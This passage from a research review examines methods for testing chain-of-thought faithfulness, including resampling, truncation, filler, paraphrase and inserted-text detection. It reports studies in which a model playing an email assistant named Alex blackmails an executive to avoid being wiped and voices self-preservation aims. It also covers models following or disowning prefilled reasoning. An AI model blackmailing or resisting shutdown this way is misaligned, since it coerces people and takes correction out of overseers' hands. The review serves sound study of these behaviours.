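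*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) recommends training the model on altered inputs before explaining it. In tests on BERT, an older language model, this made the altered inputs much less out of distribution, judging by the model's accuracy on them. This approach does not help a researcher who wants to study an existing model without changing it. Retraining may also introduce errors, since *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that the scores from Hooker and colleagues' retraining method have a persistent bias related to blurriness.

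### Measuring what the model would write

Measuring how likely a model is to write something is easier, because researchers can read each token's probability directly from an open model. The surprisal of a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. *InT* (2026) uses this quantity, under the name negative log-likelihood, to compare how on-policy different reasoning traces are.

Adding up the surprisal of a whole sentence can be misleading, because a long and perfectly ordinary sentence is also improbable. The number needs to be compared with the model's entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, which is the average surprisal of a token that the model draws for itself. Suppose that at the point where the Huhulian trace gives the second figure, a model assigns 0.998 to "24" and 0.0005 to each of four other numbers, including "20". Compare that false figure with a correct sentence of 20 tokens,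 each of which was one of two equally likely choices:

| Text | Surprisal | Average for the model's own text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sentence of 20 tokens | 20 × 0.69 = 13.9 | 13.9 |
| The false figure "20" | 7.6 | 0.017 |

The correct sentence has the higher total surprisal, but it is exactly as surprising as the model's own writing would be. The false figure is over 400 times as surprising as that baseline. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) accounts for the baseline by using (S − H)/H, where S is the text's surprisal and H is the surprisal expected of the model's own writing. The result is zero for the correct sentence and about 440 for the false figure.

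A researcher could also compare an inserted mistake with the model's natural errors. The fairest comparison would use false steps that the model wrote for the same question, because its errors on harder questions may have lower surprisal. The researcher could then keep only inserted mistakes whose surprisal falls in the same range. The NLDD experiments used a related rule that excluded edits that made the text much less predictable.

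### Does surprise change the output?

G. and Lindsey found that unexpected text affects a model even when its content is ordinary. They had five chat models read answers to the same 20 prompts, some written by the model itself and some by the other four. Every model had lower entropy when reading its own answers, so it was more certain about what came next. The gap was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 nats for those with about 70 billion. (A nat is the unit of surprisal and entropy when the logarithm is natural.)

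Texts that differ in how surprising they are also differ in other ways, so G. and Lindsey also intervened inside Llama-3.1-70B. They found a pattern in its activations that tracks how unlikely the latest token was. Pushing the activations towards high surprise raised the model's entropy, and pushing them towards low surprise lowered it, even though the text stayed the same. This is good evidence that surprise has an effect of its own. But higher entropy does not necessarily change an answer, and the experiments used simple chat prompts instead of reasoning traces.

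An edit that reuses a model's own words is on-policy only if those words also fit what comes before them. G. and Lindsey took the opening "Haggis is" from the model's reply to a request to describe haggis, and pasted it after a request to think of any food. The model's entropy was higher there than after the original request.

### Resampling a sentence

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should study the range of traces a model might write, instead of editing a single trace. It calls an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text from the trace so far, and off-policy otherwise.

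Their main example is a fictional scenario in which a model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's emails. Alex learns that an executive called Kyle is going to wipe it that afternoon, and that Kyle is having an affair. Some traces end with Alex threatening to expose him. Macar and colleagues took 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and measured the importance of each sentence as follows:

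1. Keep everything before the sentence.
2. Let the model write a new sentence and continue to the end, 100 times.
3. Set aside the attempts in which the new sentence means much the same as the original.
4. Compare what Alex does in the remaining attempts with what it does when the original sentence stays in place.

Call the original sentence Sᵢ and its replacement Tᵢ. If A is Alex's action with the original sentence and A′ its action after resampling, then

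importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

The sign ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning, which the researchers judged with a numerical measure of similarity. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For distributions p′ and p over the possible actions x, it equals Σ p′(x) ln[p′(x)/p(x)].

Suppose there are only two outcomes, and that Alex resorts to blackmail 60% of the time with the original sentence and 40% of the time without it. The importance is

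0.4 × ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.08

If the rate had risen to 80% instead, the importance would have been about 0.09. The score therefore measures how much a sentence matters but not whether it makes blackmail more or less likely.

This procedure has a contrast class, although Macar and colleagues do not use the term. The class contains every sentence with a different meaning that the model might have written at that point, weighted by how often the model writes it. These frequencies act as the statistical normality weights that a researcher would otherwise have to choose.

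### The same kind of thought from four sources

To compare resampling with ordinary editing, Macar and colleagues inserted six types of sentences that might deter Alex: alternative options, consequences, doubt (e.g. "But I'm not sure"), ethical considerations (e.g. "But is that ethical?"), pauses and questions about the current approach.

They wrote some of the sentences by hand and took others from other models' traces or from different traces by the same model. They count all of these as off-policy. For the on-policy version, they had the model write possible next sentences and kept those that expressed the intended meaning.

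The off-policy sentences had almost no effect on how often Alex chose blackmail. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, reducing blackmail by up to 100% for some targets. The pattern was similar in a whistleblowing scenario, and when the researchers chose the positions at random instead of picking the most important ones.

They also examined the 128 characters on either side of each insertion. The model might continue as if nothing had happened, acknowledge the sentence but keep to its plan, or change its plan. The table gives the percentages for no effect and for a change of plan, including results for competition maths problems from the paper's appendix:

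| Source of sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: new plan | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: new plan | Maths: no effect | Maths: new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 14.0 | 78.5 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 25.7 | 70.5 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Same model, different trace | 27.6 | 62.0 | 17.8 | 77.8 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
| Resampled | 11.4 | 67.4 | 7.1 | 87.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

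In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as the others. But it changed its plan nearly as often for the others (62.0% to 64.7%) as for resampled sentences (67.4%). The local results therefore don't explain why only the resampled sentences had large effects on the final decision.

Part of the explanation may be that a new plan is not always better. In one example, after a handwritten sentence questioning its approach, the model stopped thinking about Kyle's passcode and began to consider exploiting his affair.

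Macar and colleagues think that off-policy edits shift the trace away from the model's usual distribution and trigger error correction, so the model ignores or overwrites them. But a model processes pasted text exactly as it processes its own, so the four groups can differ only in their words and where those words appear. A sentence taken from another trace might also be one the model could easily have written here, which would make it on-policy by their definition.

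The resampled sentences may have worked better because they were more specific. In one trace, the model speculated that Kyle's lover might have his passcode, and the resampled sentence was "However, that's speculative." That rejects a particular idea, while "But I'm not sure" leaves unclear what is in doubt. A sentence chosen for one meaning can also add another. A published example of a pause, "Alternatively, suggest a delay to reassess", also proposes something for Alex to do.

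Resampling also introduces a selection problem. A researcher can insert a resampled doubt only where the model sometimes generates one, and at those points the model may already be close to changing its answer. If the resampled group omits positions with no suitable candidate but the handwritten group includes them, resampled doubts will seem to have a larger effect than they do.

Macar and colleagues let an AI agent construct the sentences with access to the model's token probabilities, so that it could choose likelier words, but these sentences still had less effect than resampled ones. They conclude that matching the model's distribution matters more than the probability of individual tokens. The resampled sentences may also have had more effect because their content was more relevant. A researcher could separate the two explanations by having a second model reword each resampled sentence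 while keeping its specific objection to the plan.

The maths results were different. Handwritten sentences had no effect least often (9.2%), and resampled sentences most often (32.3%). Resampled sentences still scored highest on a separate 0-to-5 scale for the size of the local change, at 3.84 compared with 3.49 to 3.59 for the other types. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context than strategic reasoning does.

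Most corruption tests use questions with right answers, so the maths results are probably more relevant to them than the blackmail results. However, the maths results come from inserting remarks such as doubts and questions, so they do not show how a model would react to a false figure.

### Text from a slightly different context

Text can be somewhat off-policy and still have a steady influence. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model exam questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they picked a trace that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted the opening of that trace after the same question without the hint, let the model continue 100 times, and repeated this with longer and longer openings.

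The share of continuations that reached the hinted answer usually rose gradually as the opening grew, without a jump at any one sentence. The model had written the opening for a prompt with the hint, but it did not immediately backtrack when given it without the hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which a hint slightly biases many small choices about what to recall and when to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces with a hint.

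### Ideas that come back

Resampling also exposes a problem with deleting a sentence once, which is that the model may write the same idea again. Suppose Alex resorts to blackmail in 80% of continuations when a sentence containing the plan is present. After the researcher removes the sentence, the plan returns in 90% of continuations, and 80% of those still end in blackmail. If the plan never returns, only 20% do. The overall rate after one deletion is

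0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74

Deleting the plan lowers the blackmail rate by only 6 points, even though the rate is 60 points lower when the plan is absent throughout. The repeated 24% in the Huhulian trace similarly masked the effect of a deletion, but that second copy was in the trace before the deletion.

Macar and colleagues call the persistence of an idea its resilience. They resample from the position of a sentence and look for the closest match in the new text. If the match is close enough, they resample again from there. The resilience score is the number of rounds the idea survives. They then calculate a second version of importance, using only continuations from which the idea is completely absent:

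importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

All types of sentence in the blackmail traces had roughly similar importance on the ordinary measure, but on the new one, sentences that made plans stood out. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had almost no effect on the new measure (about 0.001 to 0.003), and they disappeared after only one to four rounds. Macar and colleagues suggest that these statements are rationalisations, but do not claim to have settled whether self-preservation influences the models.

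The new measure has its own selection problem, because continuations in which the plan never returns may be unusual in other ways. If Alex decides early to accept being shut down, it has no reason to plan blackmail, so the decision would cause the plan's absence rather than result from it. The 60-point difference in the invented example could therefore overstate the plan's effect, while the 6-point difference understates it.

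### When an unlikely edit is the right test

Resampling can test only what the model might write. If a model copies the 24% correctly 999 times out of 1,000, a researcher would need about 1,000 attempts to get one false figure. Resampling also takes a lot of computation, which Macar and colleagues give as the method's main limitation. At 100 continuations per sentence, a trace of 50 sentences takes 5,000 continuations.

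A corrupted trace can be worth testing even if the model would be unlikely to write it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) points out that inserting text lets evaluators put a model into rare states without waiting for them to occur naturally. People also edit traces in practice, and Napa and colleagues mention supplying reasoning from a stronger model and removing steps that might lead to unsafe output. Researchers therefore have to give a model flawed traces from other sources to learn how it responds to them.

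A mistake the model is unlikely to make can also be informative, as with the earlier change from 24% to 52%. Even if the model would rarely write 52% itself, the strangeness of that figure alone would be unlikely to lead it to 15.6%.

Where the effect is less specific, a control can help. Suppose a second model writes both a false version of a sentence and a correct version in similar wording. If the original answer has a probability of 0.95 after the model's own sentence, 0.91 after the correct substitute and 0.30 after the false one, the unfamiliar wording accounts for 0.04 of the drop and the falsehood for 0.61. But the control cannot separate the effect of the falsehood from the effect of an unexpected number, because a model that is nearly certain of 24% gives any other figure a low probability.

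### Do models notice the edit?

A model might also treat a corrupted trace differently because it can tell that someone has changed it. Models rarely report this unless asked. Napa and colleagues found that four open reasoning models detected changes to their traces no better than chance without a warning, and only modestly better with one. The models often failed to notice even when the last half of a trace was deleted. They were about as good at spotting changes in other models' traces as in their own, so they seem to notice odd reasoning in general rather than departures from their own style.

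A model can react strongly to an edit without mentioning it. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) asked 19 open models simple questions and replaced every "the" they wrote with an unrelated word, such as "scarf". Surprisal rose after the swaps in every model. Depending on the model, 62% to 97% of replies became incoherent or repetitive or dwelt on the odd word. Yet fewer than 0.1% of all replies stated that a word had been substituted. When models remarked on the odd word, they usually explained it as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the question.

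G. and Lindsey's experiments help explain how this is possible. They asked Llama-3.1-70B whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. They could reverse its verdict by altering its stored internal information about the user's request, even after the answer was complete. The part of the change that lay along the model's representations of surprise and entropy had no effect, while the rest reproduced the whole effect. Reacting to surprising text and reporting it therefore seem to depend on different mechanisms, at least in this model.

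A faithfulness test's result may depend on whether the inserted text matches what the model was going to write. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a model's reply, and the model later called it an accident. When they also added a representation of "bread" to the model's earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intentional.

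Some newer models are better at detecting inserted text. Wang and colleagues used trivial choices, such as indie games or blockbuster games, on which a model had a stable preference. They inserted text arguing for the other option and later asked the model whether any of its earlier text was not its own. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where the text appeared, and never flagged untouched text. With the most helpful prompting, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning. (For closed models like this one, the inserted reasoning was in a visible block and not in the model's native hidden trace.)

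Detecting the inserted text and resisting it were largely separate. When Wang and colleagues inserted the start of an answer, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged the text but still went along with it in 28% of cases. When they inserted reasoning, it returned to its own preference without flagging anything in 25% of cases. A corruption test would count these 25% as unchanged answers, which are ambiguous in the same way as answers that stay the same after a mistake is inserted.

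Wang and colleagues also tested what makes a model resist inserted reasoning. Rewriting the reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models much more likely to detect it, but had little consistent effect on whether they followed it. The position the text argued for had a far larger effect. In all eight models, the odds of resisting were at least six times higher when the text opposed the model's preference than when it supported it. Unfamiliar style may therefore be a smaller problem for corruption tests than Macar and colleagues' blackmail results suggest, although trivial preferences are very different from multi-step reasoning.

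Accidental clues can also affect whether a model disowns text. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests with longer transcripts, the software had added hidden formatting tags to messages written by GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that it had not written the messages, and removing the tags substantially changed how often it disowned the text.

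## Where the tests agree and disagree

Checking whether a faithfulness test works requires traces known to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava create them by editing models. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they make one copy of a model treat Rihanna as a researcher and another treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer "No", but for different reasons. An explanation that calls her a researcher is therefore faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

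They then give one of the copies both explanations, each in the place of its trace, and run the faithfulness test on each. The test's diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which the faithful explanation gets the higher score:

D = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[F(faithfulᵢ) > F(unfaithfulᵢ)]

N is the number of pairs, F is the test's score, and the bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Random scores would give 0.5. For truncation, filler and mistakes, F is the absolute change in the probability of the model's top answer. For paraphrase, F is 1 minus that change.

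These are the results for Qwen 2.5-7B (Q) and Gemma 2 9B (G) on four tasks:

| Corruption | Fact-checking, Q | Fact-checking, G | Analogies, Q | Analogies, G | Counting objects, Q | Counting objects, G | Multi-step questions, Q | Multi-step questions, G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.501 | 0.300 | 0.468 | 0.286 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.554 | 0.551 | 0.432 | 0.266 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
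| Mistake | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.580 | 0.599 | 0.579 | 0.417 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| Paraphrase | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.561 | 0.509 | 0.609 | 0.581 | 0.510 | 0.535 |

Paraphrase scores above 0.5 in all eight columns, but the difference is significant in only five. No test, including three others that Zaman and Srivastava tried, scores significantly above chance in every column. Filler has the highest score in the table and also the two lowest.

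Even for Qwen, the 0.824 depends on the setup. In the main experiment, Zaman and Srivastava edited the model by stating the new fact in its prompt and supplied ready-made explanations. When they changed the model's parameters instead, filler's score on fact-checking fell to 0.459. It was 0.475 when the model wrote its own explanations, and 0.299 for the instruction-tuned version.

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the editing method makes little difference, because the scores from the two methods correlate at 0.90 or higher on each task. But two of the eight scores in each comparison come from tests that score close to zero under either method, which inflates the correlation. Without those two, the correlation on fact-checking falls from 0.91 to about −0.37.

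Another limitation is that the explanations were ready-made. This ensured that each text stated the intended reason, but the model did not write them and might never have done so. The labels also depend on how well the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by measuring whether the faithful explanation was more predictable to the edited model than the unfaithful one. It nearly always was on fact-checking, but less than half the time on analogies, probably because the edits contradicted well-known facts about capital cities. The analogy scores are therefore weak evidence for or against any test.

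### Scores that point the wrong way

A test with no information about faithfulness should score about 0.5. Filler scored 0.266 for Gemma on counting, so it usually gave the unfaithful explanation the higher score. The pattern was stronger in larger models. On the same task, filler scored 0.330, 0.195 and 0.084 for instruction-tuned Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, while paraphrase scored 0.741, 0.847 and 0.936.

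The two series are almost mirror images, and the scoring rules may explain why, although Zaman and Srivastava do not discuss this. The filler test gives a higher score when the answer probability changes, while the paraphrase test gives a higher score when it stays the same. If an unfaithful explanation conflicts with the fact in the prompt, the model's answer may be less stable, so any edit will tend to change its probability more. The filler test would then score the unfaithful explanation higher, and the paraphrase test would score the faithful one higher. The paraphrase test could therefore do well without detecting anything hidden in the wording.

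Taking the absolute change can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the probability of "No" is 0.98 after the faithful explanation, 0.90 after the unfaithful one and 0.96 after a row of dots. The absolute changes are 0.02 and 0.06, so the unfaithful explanation scores higher. Replacing the faithful explanation with dots lowered the probability, though, while replacing the unfaithful one raised it. A score that kept the sign would give 0.02 and −0.06, which ranks them correctly.

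The FaithCoT-Bench audit by Angdembay and colleagues found a similar reversal with human labels. Both the step-removal score and a form of truncation test tended to rank unfaithful traces above faithful ones. The truncation test measured how much a model's answer probabilities shifted as each further step of the trace became available, and it ranked faithful traces above unfaithful ones only about 37% of the time.

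They explained the step-removal result by saying that a model can recover a missing step if it solved the problem itself. Something similar may happen in Zaman and Srivastava's main experiment, where the edited fact stays in the prompt throughout. A faithful explanation mostly repeats that fact, so the model loses little when dots replace the explanation. In both studies, the error may be to treat a measure of dependence as a measure of faithfulness.

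Other disagreements need to be sorted in the same way. Two tests that use different alternatives or outcomes measure different things, so both results can be right. Regeneration and the choice of sample also change what a test measures, but they introduce errors if a researcher ignores them. Unfamiliar text and tied scores are mostly sources of error.

### Different alternatives

Resck and colleagues applied four corruptions to the same kinds of questions in eight languages, from English to Yoruba, to learn whether models depend more on their traces in languages with less text to learn from. The table shows how the effect of each corruption changes when the amount of text in a language increases tenfold. A negative number means answers depend more on the trace in languages with less text, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant trend. The three outcomes use different units, so the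 sizes of numbers can be compared only within a column.

| Corruption | Knowledge: probability drop | Knowledge: log-probability drop | Knowledge: changed answers | Reasoning: probability drop | Reasoning: log-probability drop | Reasoning: changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.015 | −0.08 | 0.013 | 0.024* | 0.24* | 0.014* |
| Filler tokens | −0.014 | −0.15* | −0.002 | 0.021 | 0.08 | 0.023* |
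| Mistake | −0.020* | −0.16* | −0.014* | −0.004 | 0.01 | −0.002 |
| Paraphrase | −0.015* | −0.22* | −0.012* | −0.013* | −0.03 | −0.015* |

On knowledge questions, the mistake and paraphrase tests show the same trend for every outcome. Resck and colleagues suggest that a model relies on its reasoning more often when it cannot recall the answer.

On the reasoning questions, which were mostly mathematical, truncating the trace changed more answers in languages with more text, while paraphrasing it changed more answers in languages with less. Both trends were significant. On the four-place account, which Resck and colleagues do not use, these results are compatible because the two tests compare the trace with different alternatives. For example, a model might benefit more from finishing a calculation in English than in Yoruba, but still be easier to mislead in Yoruba.

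If the tests all measured one property, training a model to score higher on one should also raise its scores on the others. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* checked this with a training method called FaithMATE. For each question, the researchers sampled 40 traces from a model and scored them with one test. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring trace or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one.

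They trained three models in both ways for each of the four corruption tests, then scored each on the other three tests. Scores improved in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. Truncation and filler scores improved most often, in 28 of 36 cases each. Paraphrase scores improved in only 19 of 36, about the rate expected by chance.

Truncation and filler are closely related, probably because both remove reasoning. When researchers merged a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for truncation with one trained for filler, the truncation score rose from 0.12 to 0.38 and the filler score from 0.15 to 0.38. Neither kind of training alone had come close to these scores. The merged model did worse on paraphrase than the original model.

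Training on mistakes lowered the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases. The researchers suggest that the two tests may conflict, because one rewards sensitivity to changes and the other rewards stability. But the paraphrase score fell in all six cases on OpenBookQA and only two of six on LogiQA, so the conflict depends on the questions as well as the tests.

These results do not show that the tests share a common core of faithfulness. Most average gains from one corruption test to another were only 0.01 to 0.02. Accuracy on OpenBookQA also rose by an average of 6 to 8 percentage points, so better general reasoning may explain some of the shared improvement. The researchers read the traces with the largest gains and found that improvements shared by several tests came mainly from closer agreement between the reasoning and the chosen option.

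### Different ways to score the same edit

In the language results, whether filler has a significant trend depends on which outcome is measured, even though the edits are the same. The trend is significant on knowledge questions only for the drop in log-probability, and on reasoning questions only for the number of changed answers.

A probability drop and a log-probability drop can differ because the first measures absolute change and the second relative change. If the probability of an answer falls from 1 to 0.01, the probability drop is 0.99 and the log-probability drop is 4.6. If it falls from 1 to 0.0001, the probability drop is almost the same, at 0.9999, but the log-probability drop doubles to 9.2. Neither measure is wrong, but a few extreme cases can strongly influence an average log-probability drop.

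Counting changed answers discards more information than measuring probabilities. For one-word mistakes, the two probability measures ranked individual traces almost identically, but their rank correlation with changed answers was only 0.48. Most of the drops in probability were too small to change the answer.

An average also combines how often an edit has an effect with how large the effect is. On knowledge questions, a one-word mistake noticeably lowered the probability of the answer in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba. When there was an effect, its size showed no significant trend across languages. The average is therefore higher in languages with less text because more answers depend on the trace, not because each one depends on it more strongly.

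Zaman and Srivastava also compared continuous scores, which are based on probabilities, with yes-or-no scores. On fact-checking with Qwen, filler's diagnosticity was 0.824 with continuous scores and 0.008 with yes-or-no scores. They conclude that continuous scores are better at detecting faithfulness. That may be true, but the formula for diagnosticity exaggerates the difference because it counts a tie as a failure.

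Suppose a yes-or-no test gives both explanations the same score in 90 of 100 pairs and ranks 8 of the other 10 correctly. Its diagnosticity is 0.08, even though it correctly ranked 80% of the pairs it scored differently. Counting each tie as half a success would give 0.53. The published 0.008 therefore does not mean that the yes-or-no version ranked the explanations wrongly 99% of the time, and 0.5 is the wrong chance level for it.

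Sometimes two researchers agree on what changed but disagree about whether it counts as faithful. On knowledge questions, both mistakes and paraphrases changed more answers in languages with less text. Under Lanham and colleagues' scoring, traces in those languages would look more faithful when tested with mistakes and less faithful when tested with paraphrases. More data of the same kind would not resolve this conflict, because it depends on whether the paraphrases kept the content of the trace.

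### Regeneration and unfamiliar text

The mistake and paraphrase rows in the language table differ in procedure as well as in the type of edit. Resck and colleagues let the model finish the trace after a paraphrase, but after a mistake they put the original answer back and measured its probability. A larger effect for paraphrase could therefore come from the new wording or from what the model wrote next.

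Different results with and without regeneration are compatible, provided that the researcher has subtracted the changes that any fresh continuation would produce.

It isn't always clear which version researchers used. In the main description of FaithMATE, the model regenerates the rest of the trace after a mistake, but the appendix describes replacing one word anywhere in the trace and then asking the model again for just the answer. The two designs could give different scores for the same model.

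Unfamiliar text adds error to measurements of the effect of missing reasoning. A comparison within the same experiment can remove some of this error. For example, filler such as rows of dots might disrupt a model more in Yoruba than in English. If it disrupts knowledge and reasoning questions equally, subtracting the trend for one type of question from the trend for the other cancels the disruption. Resck and colleagues found that the difference between the two types was most robust under filler, where it was significant in 19 of 21 versions of the analysis. Their filler results are therefore more reliable as a comparison between question types than as a measure of how much any one answer depends on the trace.

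Filler also has the advantage of not needing a second model to write the edit. In the mistake test, Resck and colleagues asked a model to replace one word with its opposite, but only 49% to 67% of the edits, depending on the language, were single replacements. Some edits rewrote or shortened the whole trace, mostly in Swahili and Bengali. When they kept only single replacements, the log-probability trend on knowledge questions weakened from −0.16 to −0.10 but remained significant. Part of the original trend probably came from larger edits in some languages.

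### Which traces enter the average

Researchers often keep only the questions that the model answered correctly. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, calculate how this changes the result. They gave models multi-step arithmetic problems, then gave them the same problems with one intermediate value changed. They counted a model as faithful on a problem if it gave the new correct answer, which a program computed.

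Let A be 1 if the model answers the changed problem correctly and 0 if not, and let C be the same for the original problem. The gap between the score for correctly answered problems and the score for all problems is

P(A = 1 | C = 1) − P(A = 1) = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

Cov(A, C) is the covariance, which is positive if success on one problem tends to go with success on the other. This equation always holds, regardless of why the two are related.

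GLM-5.3 answered 51.5% of the original problems correctly. Its faithfulness score was 50.7% on all 1,000 problems and 58.1% on those it answered correctly. It succeeded on both versions of a problem 0.581 × 0.515 = 29.9% of the time. If success on one version were independent of success on the other, the figure would have been 0.507 × 0.515 = 26.1%. The difference, 0.038, is the covariance, and dividing it by 0.515 gives the gap of 7.4 percentage points between the two faithfulness scores. The same figures imply a score of about 43% on the problems GLM-5.3 got wrong.

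The gap was also positive for three other models, at 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, but only the 6.0-point gap was statistically significant. Difficulty seems to be part of the reason. Differences in the number of operations account for 43% of the gap for GLM-5.3, although Pan and Pan do not claim that this share is a causal effect.

The gap may be a different size in corruption tests, because Pan and Pan changed the problem rather than the model's trace. Their measure of faithfulness is also close to a measure of accuracy, since the model has to solve a second, very similar problem. Unsurprisingly, a model does better on the second problem when it has solved the first.

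In a corruption test, the gap can reverse. Models often depend less on their traces for questions they find easy, which they also tend to answer correctly. The group averages that Angdembay and colleagues report for step removal fit this pattern, since keeping only correct answers would lower the average score from about 0.32 to 0.27.

Selection can also affect a trend. When Resck and colleagues kept only correct answers, the log-probability trend for mistakes on knowledge questions weakened from −0.16 to −0.08 and was no longer significant. Their sample was already selective, because the models produced a usable trace and answer for 97% of the questions in English but only 35% in Yoruba, and they might have behaved differently on the rest.

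Pan and Pan reviewed 18 papers and found several other selection rules. Some researchers keep only questions where the model gives the same answer with and without a trace, and others keep only those where a hint changed the answer. A result for such a group is not wrong, but applying it to all of a model's traces is misleading.

The mix of right and wrong answers also matters for comparisons with human labels. In FaithCoT-Bench, 69% of the traces that experts considered unfaithful ended in a wrong answer. Angdembay and colleagues found that calling every trace with a wrong answer unfaithful gave an AUROC of 0.696. None of the automatic scores they tested did better, even after they reversed the ones that did worse than chance. A test could therefore appear to detect unfaithful reasoning when it only detects wrong answers.

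A language model that judged faithfulness by reading the traces did better, with an AUROC of 0.782. It reached 0.830 on correct answers and 0.679 on incorrect ones, so it was not just detecting errors. But the experts also judged the traces by reading them, so the language model may have agreed with them only because it relied on the same features of the text.

The audit also found a simpler error in the benchmark's documentation, which had swapped the codes for correct and incorrect answers. The maintainers fixed it in July 2026, but anyone who relied on the earlier version would have assigned results to the wrong group.

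### The corruptions side by side

The question stays the same in every case below.

| Corruption | Alternative to the original trace | What else is held fixed | What a changed answer shows | What an unchanged answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Only the opening of the trace, or nothing | The text before the cut | The answer depended on having the rest of the trace, unless the abrupt ending disrupted the model | Whether the model used the missing steps when it had them |
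| One step deleted | The trace without that step | All the other steps | The answer depended on that step even with the others present, unless the gap disrupted the model | Whether another step repeats the information, or the model worked it out again |
| Filler tokens | A row of dots | Roughly the length, if the researcher matches it | The answer depended on having the trace rather than dots, which may have an effect of their own | Whether the model would follow a trace that argued for another answer |
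| Mistake, rest regenerated | A false sentence and whatever the model writes after it | The sentences before the mistake | The mistake changed where the reasoning led, if the change exceeds chance variation | Whether the model ignored the mistake, corrected it or reached the same option anyway |
| Mistake, later text kept | The same trace with one false sentence | Every other sentence | The answer depended on that sentence despite the later text | Whether the model copied an answer stated later in the trace |
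| Paraphrase | The same content in different words | The content, if the paraphrase is accurate | The wording mattered, or the paraphrase changed the content | Whether the model used the trace at all |
| Answer line replaced | The same steps with a different last sentence | The steps before it | The answer depended on the stated answer, or the new sentence had its own effect | Whether the model worked from the steps or directly from the question |
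| Sentence resampled | A sentence with a different meaning that the model might have written | The text before it | The original sentence made a difference compared with the model's likely alternatives, if the change exceeds chance variation | Whether the same idea came back later in the trace |
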